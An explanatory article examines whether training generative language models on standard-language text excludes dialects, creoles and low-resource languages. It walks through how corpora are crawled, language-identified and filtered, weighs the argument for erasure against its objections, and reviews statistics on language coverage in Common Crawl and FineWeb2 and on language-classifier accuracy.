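# Does training generative AI on standard language erode data from low-resource language varieties and the cultural knowledge they carry?

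## Standard language, other varieties, and how a language model is trained

Generative language models, including those behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from enormous collections of text, most of it in the standard form of a few large languages, such as the English of newspapers and textbooks or the German taught in German schools. Developers then train the models further on example answers and human ratings that usually follow the same norms. Some linguists and computer scientists argue that this practice displaces dialects, creoles and minority languages, along with the cultural knowledge recorded in them.

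### Varieties and their rules

Linguists use the word "variety" for any form of a language that a group of people share, so English as a whole is a variety, and so is the English of Glasgow. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, define a variety more strictly as a population of texts, including conversations, that share a kind of speaker, a kind of occasion and a period. In their scheme, a dialect is a variety associated with certain people, such as those of one region, class or ethnic group, and a register is a variety associated with a kind of occasion. A contract and a phone call home are in different registers even if the same lawyer produces both. A chatbot that answers everyone in the style of a business email therefore uses one register as well as one dialect.

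The word "variety" also lets linguists avoid arguing about what counts as a language. People usually draw the line between "language" and "dialect" on social and political grounds, according to the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997). For example, Swedish and Norwegian are considered separate languages even though their speakers generally understand each other. Speakers of different kinds of Chinese often cannot understand each other, but these are popularly called dialects.

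The society passed its resolution after a school board in Oakland, California, decided to take the speech of many of its African American pupils into account when teaching them Standard English, the variety that American schools and newspapers use. Much of the press and public treated that speech as slang or bad grammar. The linguists replied that it is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". Researchers' names for it include African American English, African American Vernacular English and, commonly now, African American Language (AAL).

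One of its rules concerns the word "be". In AAL, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. To say that she is singing now, a speaker would use "Sue singing" or "Sue is singing". The *Survey chapter* on African American English in APiCS Online, an online atlas of pidgins and creoles, has two sentences that show how exact the rule is. Speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", meaning that this is where churches usually have them. They reject "The baptismal pool be behind the choir stands", because habitual "be" describes something that recurs, and a single pool stays in one place. Someone who was simply getting "is" wrong would have no reason to accept the first sentence and reject the second.

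In Bavarian, a group of dialects in southern Germany, Austria and northern Italy, the word *wenn* ("if" or "when") takes an ending when the subject is "you", whereas in Standard German it never changes form. *MaiBaam Annotation Guidelines* (Blaschke, Kovačić and colleagues, 2024) gives the example *wennsd af Minga kimmsd*, "when you come to Munich", where *-sd* marks a singular "you". The plural ending is *-ds*. Speakers can add the full pronoun for emphasis and keep the ending, as in *wennsd du*. Linguists still dispute whether *-sd* is a true ending or a shortened pronoun attached to the word before it.

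### How one variety becomes the standard

A standard variety is the one that schools teach, grammars and dictionaries record, and readers expect in formal writing. *Dialect, Language, Nation* (Haugen, 1966) describes how a local way of speaking becomes the standard, and links the process to writing and nationalism. Influential people first select one variety, often that of a capital or a court. Scholars then codify it in spelling rules and grammars. The population has to accept it, and writers have to elaborate it so that it covers law, science and whatever else a state needs.

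Norway shows how much politics shapes a standard language. When the country separated from Denmark in 1814, its only written language was Danish. Reformers later produced two Norwegian standards. One developed through spelling reforms from the Danish-influenced speech of the urban upper class. The philologist Ivar Aasen considered that speech too close to Danish, so he based the other on the dialects of western Norway. Both standards are official, though neither was more grammatical than the dialects it left out.

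In Norway and elsewhere, printers spread one written form far beyond the region it came from, and for two centuries compulsory schools taught it to children who spoke something else at home. In *Versteasch du mi?*, a paper on dialects and generative AI, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) cite the linguist Britta Schneider's point that mass literacy in standard languages produced the huge and fairly uniform stock of text that statistical models need.

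Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety is correct and the others are faulty versions of it. A person can value the standard without holding this belief. For example, the Linguistic Society of America praised Oakland's commitment to teaching Standard English in the same resolution that defended AAL. People who don't speak the standard can also hold the belief. Platzgummer and colleagues point out that more people accept a standard as the best form of their language than use it. In South Tyrol, a province in northern Italy, German speakers consider the standard of Germany the most prestigious form of German but also find it somewhat foreign.

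### Why a variety with many speakers can have little text

Most of the world's languages have no standard form, and people use many of them mainly in speech. Even when speakers write a variety, the text is often hard to collect. Platzgummer and colleagues estimate that South Tyrol's German dialects are the main everyday language of about 300,000 people. They write dialect to each other on WhatsApp and social networks, and switch to Standard German for most formal purposes. The province's brochures, laws and school essays are therefore in Standard German, while much of the written dialect is in private messages that outsiders cannot collect.

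Inconsistent spelling adds to the difficulty. Bavarian has no established orthography, as *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025) notes, so writers spell roughly as they speak, and pronunciation varies from valley to valley. The verb "to do" can appear as *tua* or *doa*. A program that counts words treats these spellings as two different words, so each looks rarer than the verb actually is. Politics can also limit how much people write in a variety. More than 40 million people speak some form of Kurdish, but several of the states they live in have suppressed it.

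Computer scientists call languages with this problem "low-resource". *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of work on Nigerian languages, classifies more than 90 per cent of some 7,170 languages this way. The term has no agreed definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviews how researchers use it and finds that their criteria include poverty and politics; a shortage of speakers, experts or devices; missing data and software; and how little say communities have in what gets built. The most common criterion is lack of data. By that criterion, a low-resource variety is one with little machine-readable text, however many people speak it.

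A language with more speakers does not always have more digital resources. Millions of people in South America speak Quechua, yet it counts as low-resource. Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000, but the language catalogue Ethnologue rates digital support for Cherokee higher.

Nigerian Pidgin, whose speakers also call it Naija, grew out of contact between English and West African languages. In *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, Adelani, Shode and colleagues (2024) report that about 120 million people speak it as a first or second language. Until recently it was mainly a spoken language. It has no standard spelling, and Wikipedia accepted it only in 2022. The BBC has run a news site in pidgin since 2017, but Adelani and colleagues argue that the site uses a different variety, West African Pidgin English, which is closer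 to English and which educated Nigerians favour. "Two persons in the car were injured" is "Two pesin in di car dey injured" in the BBC's variety and "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto" in Naija. They estimate that about 160,000 sentences are available online in the BBC's variety and 25,000 in Naija. A developer who filed both under "Nigerian Pidgin" would think there was much more Naija text than there is.

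### From a web page to a chatbot

Suppose a village club in Bavaria puts up a page in dialect about the custom of stealing a pig's head. The custom is real, and Blaschke and colleagues took one of their example sentences from the Bavarian Wikipedia article on it, *Sauschädelstöhln*. Several things have to happen before a model can learn anything from the club's page.

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, has to find the club's page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of billions of web pages. If no other site links to the club, or if the page is behind a login, it is left out before anyone has judged the club's language.

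The next step is language identification, in which a classifier labels each page by language, based on its spelling, and gives a confidence score. It can only use the labels its makers gave it, so whoever drew up the list has already decided which varieties count as languages. Bavarian may be on the list because it has an international language code, but South Tyrolean has no code of its own. The club's page might be labelled as Bavarian, as German with low confidence, or as something else entirely, because these classifiers can fail to recognise dialect text (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024, *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*). The developer, who may have no opinion about Bavarian, decides which labels to keep and how much confidence to require.

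Developers do decide what good text looks like when they design the quality filter. Its main purpose is to remove spam, gibberish and endless product lists. Some filters are simple rules, and others are classifiers that compare a page with text the developers consider good, such as encyclopedia articles. Either kind can misjudge dialect. For example, a rule might keep only German pages that contain enough common German words, such as *ich* ("I") and *wir* ("we"). The club's page uses *i* and *mia* instead, so the rule might discard it.

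If the page is kept, it joins the pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns to predict words. Developers choose how much of each source to include, and can repeat a small one several times or cut back a large one. Software then splits the text into short pieces called tokens. An algorithm picks these pieces by how often they occur, so frequent words stay nearly whole and rare ones are split into many pieces. One widely used system splits the English word "tokenization" into two tokens. Platzgummer and colleagues show that it splits the Irish equivalent, *ionchomharthú*, into five, and that some of the splits separate pairs of letters that belong together.

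During pretraining, the model takes in the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability, and it repeats this across trillions of tokens. One page about pigs' heads will barely change those numbers, but many thousands of Bavarian pages would change them noticeably. Grieve and colleagues conclude that a language model is always a model of whatever varieties its corpus contains, even when its developers do not know which those are.

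A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, corrects this by training the model on example requests paired with good answers. For example, a contractor might get the request "Write a note asking my landlord to fix the heating" and write three polite sentences in Standard English. The training program then makes those sentences more probable as a response to that request, using the same kind of adjustment as before. People write or choose these examples deliberately, often under written guidelines, so the model learns their idea of a well-written answer. Developers also have existing models write many of the examples, which passes the older models' habits to the new one.

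In preference tuning, a rater compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Suppose the request is in Nigerian Pidgin. One answer is in Pidgin and contains a small factual error, and the other is accurate and in Standard English. The rater picks the second, perhaps because of the error or because the second looks more professional, but the record contains only the choice. Developers often use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some add further reinforcement learning, such as rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. Post-training consists of instruction tuning, preference tuning and any further reinforcement learning.

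A quality filter and a rater can both favour the standard language. The filter limits which varieties a model can learn from, while the rater influences which of the varieties it has already learned appear in its answers.

### Exclusion, standardised output and loss

Writers on this subject often speak of erasure, and the word can cover three different things.

Exclusion means that text in a variety exists but does not reach training corpora. For example, people write South Tyrolean every day, but Platzgummer and colleagues describe it as largely absent from the data. A story that has only ever been told aloud is a different problem, because there is no text to exclude. Somebody would have to record it before better filters could help.

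Standardised output means a model answers in the standard variety even when the user writes in another. For example, a user in Lagos might ask in Nigerian Pidgin how to renew a passport and receive instructions in Standard English. This could happen even if the training corpus were full of Pidgin, because post-training can steer a model away from a variety it can write. The user may not mind, since many people who chat in dialect expect official information in the standard variety.

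Loss occurs outside the model, when people write or keep less text in a variety, or can find less of it, than they otherwise would. Suppose the secretary of the Bavarian club used to write its pages in dialect, but now asks a chatbot for them and posts the Standard German it produces. After ten years, there is less written Bavarian than there would have been. It is hard to estimate how much would have been written without the chatbot, because schools, television and migration were eroding dialects long before chatbots existed. Excluding a variety from a training corpus also does not necessarily cause loss, since people can keep texting their friends in dialect regardless. And if the chatbot's page correctly explains how to steal a pig's head, it preserves much of the knowledge even though it is not in dialect.

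## The argument that standard-language training erodes other varieties, and the objections

People who warn of erasure usually treat exclusion, standardised output and loss as links in one causal chain. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A classifier, such as a spam filter, benefits from seeing every kind of text that people might send it. A generator imitates its training text, so its developers prefer text that they would want it to write.
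2. Developers therefore drop much of the dialect text they could have used.
3. Models trained on what remains write the standard variety.
4. People send and publish more and more of this output.
5. Fewer people write the other varieties, because a chatbot writes for them or because the standard comes to seem the only proper form.
6. Whatever people recorded only in those varieties becomes harder to find.

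Proponents of this argument emphasise different parts of it. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, are mainly concerned that chatbots lend authority to the standard by using it as the default. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, worries about rare words and constructions, which models use less often than people do. Platzgummer and colleagues emphasise the schools and governments that made standard text plentiful. Grieve and colleagues think much of the problem starts when developers do not specify which variety they want to model. None of the four papers measures whether people write less dialect than they used to.

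### Why developers might want only standard text

Training a spam filter on Bavarian messages makes it better at sorting them, with no risk of replies in Bavarian, because the filter doesn't write any text. A chatbot does, and anything in its training text may turn up in its answers, including typing errors, insults and dialect.

An experiment on Basque supports the claim about classifiers, but only modestly. *BERnaT* (Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa et al., 2025) trained encoders, which are models that analyse text rather than write it, on two corpora, separately and together. One corpus had 1.2 billion words of mostly standard Basque from news sites, Wikipedia and other web pages. The other combined posts by about 13,000 social media users with Basque books from the 16th century to 1975, most of which predate the standard language. The researchers then tested the models on tasks such as judging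 the sentiment of a tweet.

Their largest model averaged 77.9 points on standard-language tasks after training on both corpora, against 76.8 after training on the standard one alone. On non-standard tasks, the scores were 73.8 and 73.1 respectively. The smallest model did not improve overall. The two corpora together were bigger than either alone, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of text rather than its variety. On a reasoning test in three Basque dialects, the large model trained only on standard text did slightly better than the one trained on both.

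A more serious objection to the claim about generators is that a chatbot has to understand a question in dialect before it can answer it. Developers can pretrain a model on all kinds of text and teach it their preferred style afterwards, so they don't have to remove dialect from the training data to get a chatbot that writes formal standard language.

Grieve and colleagues recommend something close to this. They blame many of a model's faults on a mismatch between its target variety, which is the one it is supposed to represent, and the variety its corpus actually represents. For example, a model intended for English in general but trained only on American text may misread a British user's "boot" (the trunk of a car) or "underground" (the subway). They argue that training should ideally start with a broad variety that includes the target and then narrow toward it. They also suggest giving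 some varieties extra weight.

Many developers filter for edited prose before pretraining. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora, describes 16 filters. The builders of one open corpus, RedPajama, trained a classifier to pick out pages that resemble Wikipedia. Another filter scores each page by how predictable it is to a small model trained on Wikipedia. These designs show what the builders considered good text, but not why. They may have wanted reliable facts and less spam, and never thought about how the model would write. If the filters remove dialect, the builders' motives don't affect the rest of the argument.

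Many researchers now take the first half of the argument for granted. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) summarises it as background: models learn mostly from standard varieties, filters make the imbalance worse, and models then perform worse in other varieties. The paper presents the link between the imbalance and the worse performance only as an association.

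### How much it matters to leave a page out

A page left out of a corpus still exists. The Bavarian club's page about pigs' heads is still online, and a chatbot that can search the web might find it. Filters are also not the main reason corpora contain so little dialect, because the web was already mostly in standard languages before anyone filtered it. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of online content is in English, which only 17 per cent of people speak.

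Proponents of the argument reply that the shortage of text results from standard language ideology, since institutions decided which languages were worth digitising. This is historically plausible, but it shifts much of the responsibility from AI developers to schools and governments, which is roughly the objectors' point.

Dialects may already be scarce on the web, but filtering can reduce their share of the training data further. Suppose a crawler collects a million pages, 1,000 of them in a dialect, and a filter keeps 80 per cent of the standard pages but only 40 per cent of the dialect ones. The dialect's share of the corpus falls by half, from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice the change in the corpus as a whole, but the model now has 400 dialect pages to learn from instead of 1,000.

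That would matter less if a model could learn the same things from standard text. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested this with mathematics, logic and planning problems written in both AAL and Standard American English. For each version, Yang calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would adjust the model's internal numbers. The gradients for two versions of the same problem differed more than those for two unrelated texts in Standard American English. So standard text is a poor substitute for AAL text in teaching a model AAL, though it may still be a good one in teaching mathematics. A gradient reflects every word the model has to predict, so unfamiliar grammar would change it even if the problem were no harder for the model to solve.

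Platzgummer and colleagues describe a slower effect. A variety with little text online gets left out of training corpora, which leaves it without good tools. Its speakers then have less reason to use it online, and the next corpus contains even less of it.

### Why models write the standard

Every language has a few very common words and many rare ones, and Vanmassenhove argues that models drop the rare ones. Suppose 95 out of 100 writers in a corpus write "I'm not" and five write "I amn't", as some people do in Scotland and Ireland. A model that matched its corpus exactly would write "amn't" 5 per cent of the time, while one that always chose the likelier form would never write it. Chatbots fall in between, so their output can be more standard than the text they learned from.

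Vanmassenhove's earlier work on machine translation found this pattern within standard French. The systems too often translated "president" as the masculine *président* instead of the feminine *présidente*, and with repeated training the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Dialect forms are rare in most corpora, so the same mechanism should affect them.

Chatbot replies fit this account. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), several of Smith's later co-authors compared messages in different varieties of English with ChatGPT's answers. For five varieties, the answers kept only 2 to 3 per cent of the distinctive features. Among the less privileged varieties, the answers tended to keep more features of those with more speakers, which suggests that the amount of training text matters.

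The effect could build up when people use models to edit. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) uses the term "prestige drift" for what may happen when a dictionary project repeatedly runs dialect text through a model. Each pass could replace a few dialect forms with standard ones, too few for an editor to notice. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so whether this happens, and how fast, is unknown.

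Developers could change the default, however. Platzgummer and colleagues note that models may already work in dialect to some degree. Platzgummer asked several models in South Tyrolean whether they understood, and they replied that they did. Companies also have a commercial reason to adapt to each user. Even in post-training, the pressure towards the standard is inconsistent. Yang found that reward models scored isolated AAL words higher than their Standard American counterparts, but scored AAL lower in some longer passages, depending on the task and the model.

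Others would keep the standard language as the default because it helps strangers understand each other and makes schools and public offices easier to run. Vanmassenhove concedes that speakers sometimes adopt a dominant language for these reasons, and that engineers may see less varied language as more efficient. Smith and colleagues answer that the benefits have always been uneven and have often come with stigma for speakers of other varieties. They add that a model, unlike a printed form, could in principle answer each person in their own variety, so nobody would have to adopt a shared one.

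That answer depends on models writing the varieties well, which Smith and colleagues are wary of. When ChatGPT imitated users' varieties, native speakers found its replies demeaning more often than speakers of standard English did. A fluent imitation could also help outsiders pose as members of a community. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct and that the communities concerned should have more say in the decision.

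### Whether chatbot text replaces dialect

Vanmassenhove places chatbots in a long line of technologies that changed language, including the printing press and spell-checkers. Spell-checkers gave an advantage to the spellings they recognised. But these earlier tools copied or corrected what people had written, whereas a generative model writes the text itself. Vanmassenhove therefore considers it much more disruptive.

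The history of printing is also somewhat reassuring, because many dialects survived it as people kept using them for things that nobody printed. Linguists use the term diglossia for a stable division between one variety for formal occasions and another for everyday life. South Tyroleans already do most of their formal writing in Standard German, so a chatbot that drafts the province's brochures does not displace a dialect. Platzgummer and colleagues expect speakers to use Standard German with language technology, and they call the risk to the dialects "remote at present", though they do not rule it out. Grieve and colleagues see machine-written text as another register, comparable to those that came with writing and digital communication.

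The effect on dialect depends largely on which texts chatbots replace. Dialect loses little if people use them for tax letters, but it could lose a great deal if people start using them for the messages to friends that they used to write in dialect.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the habit might spread because users who get worse answers in a nonstandard variety have a reason to switch to the standard. They call this "digital code switching". People also tend to trust automated systems too much, so a chatbot's fluent standard prose could strengthen the belief that the standard is the correct way to write. Both ideas are reasonable, but someone who writes prompts in Standard German may still text a sister in dialect.

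Platzgummer and colleagues add a financial reason to write in the standard language, because many providers charge by the token and models split dialect words into more tokens. This incentive is weak for English dialects. Yang found that African American Language needed only about 0.07 more tokens per word than Standard American English, and that Indian and Singaporean English typically needed fewer tokens for the same content.

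### Causes of language loss other than AI

Nearly half of the world's languages are endangered, and the threats to them long predate chatbots. In 2014, *Global distribution and drivers of language extinction risk* described languages as disappearing faster than species, and named globalisation and modernisation as the causes researchers most often listed. Vanmassenhove, citing *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021), lists population shifts, cultural dominance and environmental factors as causes. A new road, for example, might let young people leave a valley for jobs in a city where they need the majority language.

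Governments have often eroded minority languages deliberately. Turkey banned the public use of Kurdish between 1923 and 1991, and elsewhere states promoted Persian or Arabic in its place. Platzgummer and colleagues report that such policies led parents in some regions to speak the state language to their children. Shame can have a similar effect without a ban. Joshi and colleagues attribute the decline of Mauritian Creole mainly to young people's embarrassment about speaking it.

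These pressures also seem to affect whole regions. *The network nature of language endangerment hotspots* (Lee, Siew and Ng, 2022), published some months before ChatGPT's release, reports a network analysis of 3,423 at-risk languages, in which critically endangered languages tended to have similarly endangered neighbours. A researcher who found dialect writing declining in such a region today could not assume that chatbots were the cause.

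AI could still make things worse. Platzgummer and colleagues are most worried about Southern Kurdish, which has far less digital support than Central Kurdish. To save effort, developers may offer its speakers tools adapted from Central Kurdish. The researchers predict that some speakers would then switch to Central Kurdish online, while others would stop using Kurdish online and use Persian or Arabic instead. This is believable because most speakers under 50 already know their country's official language, but it is hard to test because many of them might switch anyway.

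AI may also help these varieties. Demand for training data has encouraged new collections, such as the 300 hours of speech that the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media gathered through a competition, or *Dia-Lingle* (2025), a game in which players put standard sentences into their dialect. These collections preserve a variety and can make tools for it possible, but they do not by themselves get people to use it more. Some also benefit very few people because their owners keep them private, which Platzgummer and colleagues note often happens with Kurdish data.

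### Whether the knowledge disappears too

Knowledge can outlive the variety in which people first recorded it, and converting dialect into the standard can make that knowledge easier to find. In South Tyrol, researchers adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to turn dialect recordings into Standard German text. They cut its word error rate from 56 to 12 per cent, and a heritage project is using the adapted model on archive material. Someone who searches the transcripts in Standard German may now find a story without listening to hours of tape.

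Regularising dialect spelling loses some information. Zaghouani gives the example of a Gulf Arabic word that people write as *chinna*, which reflects local pronunciation. A common system for regularising Arabic dialect spelling changes it to *kinna*. If an archive keeps only *kinna*, later readers cannot recover the local pronunciation from it. Zaghouani recommends storing the original, the regularised version and the rule that connects them.

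Text can also lose its connection to the people who created it. Smith and colleagues describe a ChatGPT add-on called "Gen Z Translator", which is presented as a source of youth slang and frequently produces AAL. The expressions remain in use, but a user would not learn from the add-on's name that they came from Black communities.

### What each step predicts

Any of these steps could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

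| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of generators prefer text they would want a model to write | They filter more strictly for generators than for classifiers, and give writing style as a reason | They keep dialect in pretraining and adjust the style only in post-training |
| Developers drop dialect text | Filters reject dialect pages more often than standard pages of similar content | Dialect has the same share of the finished corpus as of the original crawl |
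| Exclusion makes models write the standard | Adding dialect text to pretraining leads to more dialect in the answers | Models that have learned plenty of dialect still answer in the standard, which would point to post-training |
| Model output spreads into places where people used to write other varieties | Machine-written standard text grows on dialect forums, on local sites and in private messages | It grows only where people already wrote the standard |
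| People write less of their variety because of chatbots | Dialect writing falls faster than before chatbots, especially among people who use them heavily | It falls at the old rate, or equally among people who don't use chatbots |
| Knowledge recorded only in the variety becomes harder to find | Chatbots and search engines miss facts that appear only in dialect sources, even when users ask in the standard | Translation and transcription make those facts easier to find than before |

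## Counts of languages in training corpora, and whether coverage is growing

The simplest way to check whether a variety is missing from training corpora is to count its pages. Outsiders can't do this for companies' private corpora, so researchers count the public material that developers draw on, above all the Common Crawl archive. Common Crawl releases about one crawl a month, typically containing more than two billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64 per cent of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of the archive.

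### How many pages each language has

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' grammar and translation in 30 languages, lists each language's number of speakers and its share of the pages in a web crawl from March 2026. English has 41 per cent of the pages. German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and French have between 4.6 and 6 per cent each, and the shares then fall steeply. The table shows nine of the languages, all written in the Latin alphabet. The last column gives the number of pages each language would have in a crawl of two billion pages.

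| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | 820 million |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 120 million |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 23 million |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 980,000 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 760,000 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 200,000 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 60,000 |
| Guarani (Paraguay) | 6 | 0.001 | 20,000 |
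| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 2,000 |

Icelandic has about two pages per speaker, while Tagalog has one page for every 400 speakers. Fijian has nearly as many speakers as Icelandic but less than 1 per cent as many pages. *M-GATE* attributes the shortage of Tagalog pages to the Philippine internet being mostly in English.

National wealth explains part of the pattern. In August 2026, the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*. Languages of wealthy countries had plenty of addresses, while those of low- and middle-income countries had too few for their size, even when hundreds of millions of people spoke them.

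Hindi is one of the clearest cases of underrepresentation. About 7.6 per cent of the world's people speak it, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), but *Chitrakshara* (2026), a collection of text and images in Indian languages, puts its share of Common Crawl at only 0.2 per cent. Yet Hindi also accounted for an estimated 7.6 per cent of YouTube videos in 2022. Hindi speakers evidently put a great deal online, but much of it is speech, which a text crawler cannot use.

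Common Crawl measures these shares with a classifier called CLD2, which recognises 160 languages, so thousands of others have no share. It also counts each page only under the language that CLD2 lists first, so a Manila forum where people switch between Tagalog and English in every sentence might count as English. *M-GATE* warns that CLD2 probably misses pages in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

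English has a much smaller share in *WWW State of Multilingualism*, a count by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, that allows for sites publishing in several languages. In April 2026, it put English at 20 per cent of web pages, Chinese at 19 per cent and Hindi at 3.8 per cent. Tagalog had 0.76 per cent, about 76 times its share in *M-GATE*. Some of OBDILCI's figures are estimates, so errors in them could explain part of the gap. If they are roughly right, though, the crawler is missing most of the Tagalog web, and exclusion begins before developers filter the data. The crawler prioritises sites near the centre of the web's network of links, which may disadvantage sites in small languages.

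### What FineWeb2 contains

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) combines 96 web crawls, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024, into an open pretraining corpus. One crawl may catch a site that another misses. The corpus contains five billion documents, or 20 terabytes of text, and covers 1,868 language-script pairs. A language written in two scripts counts twice, as Standard Arabic does in Arabic script and in Latin letters. English is excluded because it has a separate corpus, FineWeb.

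Most of the pairs have very little text. Only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, 474 have more than 1,000, and 1,226 have more than 100. The other 642 pairs have 100 or fewer after nearly eleven years of crawls.

In 70 per cent of the pairs, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A Bible translation can teach a model much of a language's grammar, but its register is religious and its stories are the same in every language. Wikipedia can be more local; the Bavarian edition, for example, has an article on stealing pigs' heads.

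Penedo and colleagues give two reasons for the narrow range of sources. Many languages have little else online, and for many, the classifier that sorted the pages was trained mostly on the Bible. Such a classifier recognises religious text more easily than text on other subjects. Pages on other subjects may therefore exist on the web but be missing from FineWeb2, so the corpus probably makes these languages' websites look more religious than they are.

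*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million articles from state media, compared its outlets with FineWeb2. In several low-resource languages, the outlets of one or a few states supplied 5 to 18 per cent of FineWeb2's pages, compared with 0.2 per cent in Chinese. State broadcasters tend to write in an official standard, so even the small collections in these languages may lean towards formal varieties.

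Penedo and colleagues' cleaning method also affects what the corpus contains. They used a classifier called GlotLID to give each page a language label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, then removed pages that scored below a minimum set for each language. The minimum was the language's median score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For Swahili, a minimum of about 0.3 worked best in their tests, and even that removed almost 65 per cent of the pages labelled as Swahili. Some of those pages were presumably in other languages, but others may have been in a kind of Swahili that GlotLID had rarely seen.

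After removing duplicates, the researchers applied quality filters, using Wikipedia to set many of the thresholds. For one group of rules, they chose thresholds that would reject the most extreme 10 per cent of a language's Wikipedia articles. If 90 per cent of articles in a language ended at least 60 per cent of their lines with punctuation, for example, the punctuation rule would reject any page below 60 per cent, including a forum whose users rarely type full stops. For a second group, they chose thresholds that would remove the same fraction of a language's Wikipedia text as the English thresholds removed from English Wikipedia. They set thresholds for repetitive text using Common Crawl itself. Where a language had no Wikipedia, they used GlotLID's training text instead.

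The FineWeb2 team had a practical reason for using Wikipedia. They trained 207 small models on text filtered in different ways and kept the methods that led to the best test scores. Filtering improved scores in all nine languages they tried: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. None of these is a creole or a regional dialect without a standard spelling, so the experiment cannot show whether encyclopedia articles are a good standard for filtering text in Naija or Bavarian. In some languages, models trained on corpora that specialists had built by hand still outperformed those trained on FineWeb2.

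### Why classifiers mislabel small varieties

Some varieties, like South Tyrolean, have no label of their own. Even a variety that has one may share most of its words with a much larger neighbour, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Even a very accurate classifier can collect many wrong pages when a small variety is related to a much larger language. Suppose an archive contains 10,000 pages in the small variety and a billion in the large language. The classifier recognises 95 per cent of the small variety's pages, so it finds 9,500 of them. It mistakes only one in 100,000 of the large language's pages for the small variety, but that adds 10,000 wrong pages. The resulting collection has 19,500 pages, 51 per cent of them in the wrong language.

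In general:

share correct = (pages in the variety × share found) ÷ (pages in the variety × share found + pages in the large language × error rate)

With 100,000 genuine pages instead of 10,000, the same classifier would produce a collection that is 90 per cent correct. With only 10,000, the classifier would need an error rate of one in two million to reach 95 per cent.

Laboratory tests can miss this problem because they often use similar amounts of text in every language. If each test used 10,000 pages of each language, the classifier in the example would mislabel a page of the large language only once in every ten tests.

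Real corpora also contain mislabelled text. About a third of FineWeb2's languages had contamination scores above 10 per cent before a final clean-up. Penedo and colleagues note that sometimes more than 90 per cent of the text labelled as a small language is in a larger neighbouring language. Page counts alone would make such a language seem well covered.

To clean these collections, the researchers listed words that are common in each language and rare in others, and removed pages that contained none of them. In a check of three languages, this raised the proportion of correct pages by almost 30 per cent in some cases. The lists were too short or strict for some varieties, such as English-based pidgins, which share many words with English, so the researchers kept rejected pages if the web address included something like the language's name or code. This exception might save a news site with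 "pidgin" in its address but not a forum where people write Naija.

### How classifiers do on real web pages

In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight language classifiers on hand-labelled text. The text came from web pages in two crawls and an older corpus, MADLAD-400. More than 80 volunteers, most of them language technology researchers, highlighted the lines in languages they knew. The dataset has 373,230 lines in 109 varieties, though only 78 varieties have more than 100 lines, and Irish and Polish have one line each.

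The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of a language's lines and rarely gives that label to other text. They averaged the scores, weighting each language equally. For each system, the table gives one average across the languages it has labels for and another across all 109, counting any language it lacks as zero.

| System | Languages covered | Score on covered languages | Score on all 109 |
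|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| fastText | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

The best system depends on the developer's aim. CLD2 does better on the languages it covers, but it leaves out 41 of the 109. GlotLID covers more languages but makes more labeling errors. However, when the researchers pooled all their test sets and compared seven systems on 76 languages they all cover, GlotLID scored highest at 91.6, followed by CLD2 at 84.7.

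Older tests had made GlotLID look much better on small languages. It scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 93.0 on Bible verses, although the three tests cover different sets of languages. The Bible test was too easy because GlotLID's training text for many small languages came mostly from the Bible. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web pages for many languages.

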